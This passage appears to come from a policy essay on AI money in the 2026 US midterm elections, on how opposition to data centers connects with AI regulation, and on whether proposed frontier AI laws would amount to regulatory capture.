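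Bores was running in the Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that $21.3 million of the $50.7 million the two networks spent on primaries went on Bores alone. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Public First and other groups that favor AI safety rules spent $19 million supporting him, according to Fortune (2026).

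Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who got 39 percent of the vote. But Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, supported a moratorium on data centers, and promised to pursue the same AI rules as Bores, so Leading the Future defeated its target without getting a friendlier member of Congress. According to Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, the attacks may even have helped Bores, who had been polling in single digits (Axios, *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). The $19 million surely helped Bores as well.

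Elsewhere, both networks mostly backed winners. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries and only one had lost, according to a CNBC article on Rep. Lieu's website. Every candidate Public First supported had won except Bores. These records are weak evidence of the networks' influence, because super PACs often support candidates who would win anyway.

Close races in the November election were a harder test. The table shows some of them, with figures from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. The Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group, and the Guardrails Alliance is a group of workers and activists who want stronger regulation.

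| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Just over $1 million from the Alliance for a Better Future for Mike Rogers (Republican) | Rogers lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques (Republican) in the primary | Marques lost in November |
| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
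| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in the primary, then $612,000 from the Guardrails Alliance against her | Buckhout lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 from Public First for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in the primary | Ricketts won |

Most Republicans backed by AI money lost, whether the money came from supporters or opponents of regulation, which suggests that the national swing to the Democrats mattered more than the money. White also calculates that crypto and AI groups together spent $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races, but $64 million of that was crypto money in Ohio's Senate race, so the total is weak evidence about AI.

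The ads fit the idea that the fight over data centers displaces debate about regulating AI itself. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that some AI super PACs in Texas ran ads that did not mention AI. Tran finds that both networks presented AI policy as being about innovation, regulation and competition between countries, and mostly ignored the local costs that people were angry about. Democrats and their allies spent heavily on ads against data centers. Voters therefore heard a lot about data centers and much less about how companies should test their models.

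But the backlash may also have made rules on models easier to pass. Leading the Future copied a crypto super PAC that spent heavily against a few politicians to frighten the rest. According to Sledge, the super PACs avoided close races as the public turned against AI, and by late October they had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into such races. That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that AI money in politics was clearly not working. If legislators draw the same conclusion, they will have less reason to fear voting for rules the industry dislikes.

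### Politicians and campaigns that join the two causes

Some politicians and campaigners have deliberately linked opposition to data centers with regulation of AI. In December 2025, organizations calling for a national moratorium on data centers described generative AI and cryptocurrency as generational threats (The American Prospect, 2025). Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a moratorium partly because AI could put millions of people out of work (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). His bill with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would keep the pause in place until Congress regulates AI. The AI Now Institute also sees data center policy as a way for Congress to change its whole approach to AI.

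After the midterms, a Democrat closer to the political center, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado, also made the connection. In a letter to Schumer and Van Hollen, the two candidates for Senate majority leader, he mentions rising energy bills, farmers' fears about water, lost entry-level jobs and the risk of a catastrophe (Office of Sen. Hickenlooper (2026)). He asks for independent testing of models, protection against cyberattacks and biological weapons, and a special Senate committee on AI. He also suggests considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.

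This is the clearest example of carry-over, but it also illustrates the problem of targeting, because testing a model for dangerous abilities doesn't lower a family's electricity bill or protect a farmer's well. Hickenlooper also supports a more direct remedy, which is to have data centers pay for their own grid upgrades, according to Gioino (2026), in *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*.

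Other Democrats are keeping data centers separate from AI regulation. Broadband Breakfast reports that Representative Greg Landsman of Ohio plans one large data center bill on electricity costs, water use and secrecy. Senate Democrats are still debating how to pass AI safeguards quickly, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move* (2026).

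The fight over data centers could still affect AI regulation through the new Congress, even if few people voted with AI testing in mind. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, write that AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign but that the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. A Democrat who won by attacking data centers can also vote for audits of AI companies. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the election, which suggests that investors expected trouble, though we can't tell from share prices whether they feared rules on data centers or on AI models.

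### Rules that only large companies can afford

If voters are hostile to everything connected with AI, legislators may support any rule that sounds tough. Such rules can end up helping the largest companies. Suppose every AI developer has to spend $5 million a year on audits, lawyers and testing:

$5 million ÷ $50 billion in revenue = 0.01 percent

$5 million ÷ $20 million in revenue = 25 percent

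A cost that a large company would hardly notice might force a small one to close. A company like Microsoft can easily provide $100 million in collateral to connect a data center to the grid, while a start-up may have to rent computing from Microsoft instead.

*Regulatory capture* is economists' term for companies shaping rules to their own advantage. The existing state laws guard against one form of it, rules that mainly burden small companies. New York exempts developers with revenue below $500 million from its law's main requirements, and for a company just above that threshold, the $5 million would be 1 percent of revenue. So far, hostility to AI has not produced a frontier AI law that falls mainly on small companies.

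The dispute has sharpened since November 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require frontier companies to assess their models' risks and admit outside evaluators. The government could block risky training, and companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

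There are good reasons to be suspicious of Amodei's proposal. Anthropic can afford evaluators and lawyers, and a government that can block training could also keep new competitors out. Months before the proposal, Schneier and Sanders argued that heavier regulation suits Anthropic because it sells itself as the careful, law-abiding AI company. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown. They may have done so because they fear what they are building, or because they don't want to be overtaken.

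But the plan would also have disadvantages for Anthropic. It applies to frontier companies, so a start-up with a small model would be unaffected, and the waiting period would most affect whichever company had the strongest model. Sacks's side is open to a similar charge, because the White House framework favors "industry-led standards" and would stop states from penalizing developers when other people misuse their models, which would also benefit large companies.

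Even if Amodei's plan is an attempt at regulatory capture, it is weak evidence that the backlash leads to capture. Amodei is responding to dangers from the models, and the plan does not address electricity costs or data center noise. The backlash could still help the plan pass if legislators want to show they are tough on AI and a large company has a bill ready.

Whether such a law protected large companies would depend mostly on its details. If every developer had to pay for the same audits and wait months for permission to train a model, Sacks's description would fit. If small developers were exempt and newcomers got quick decisions, the main burden would fall on companies like Anthropic.
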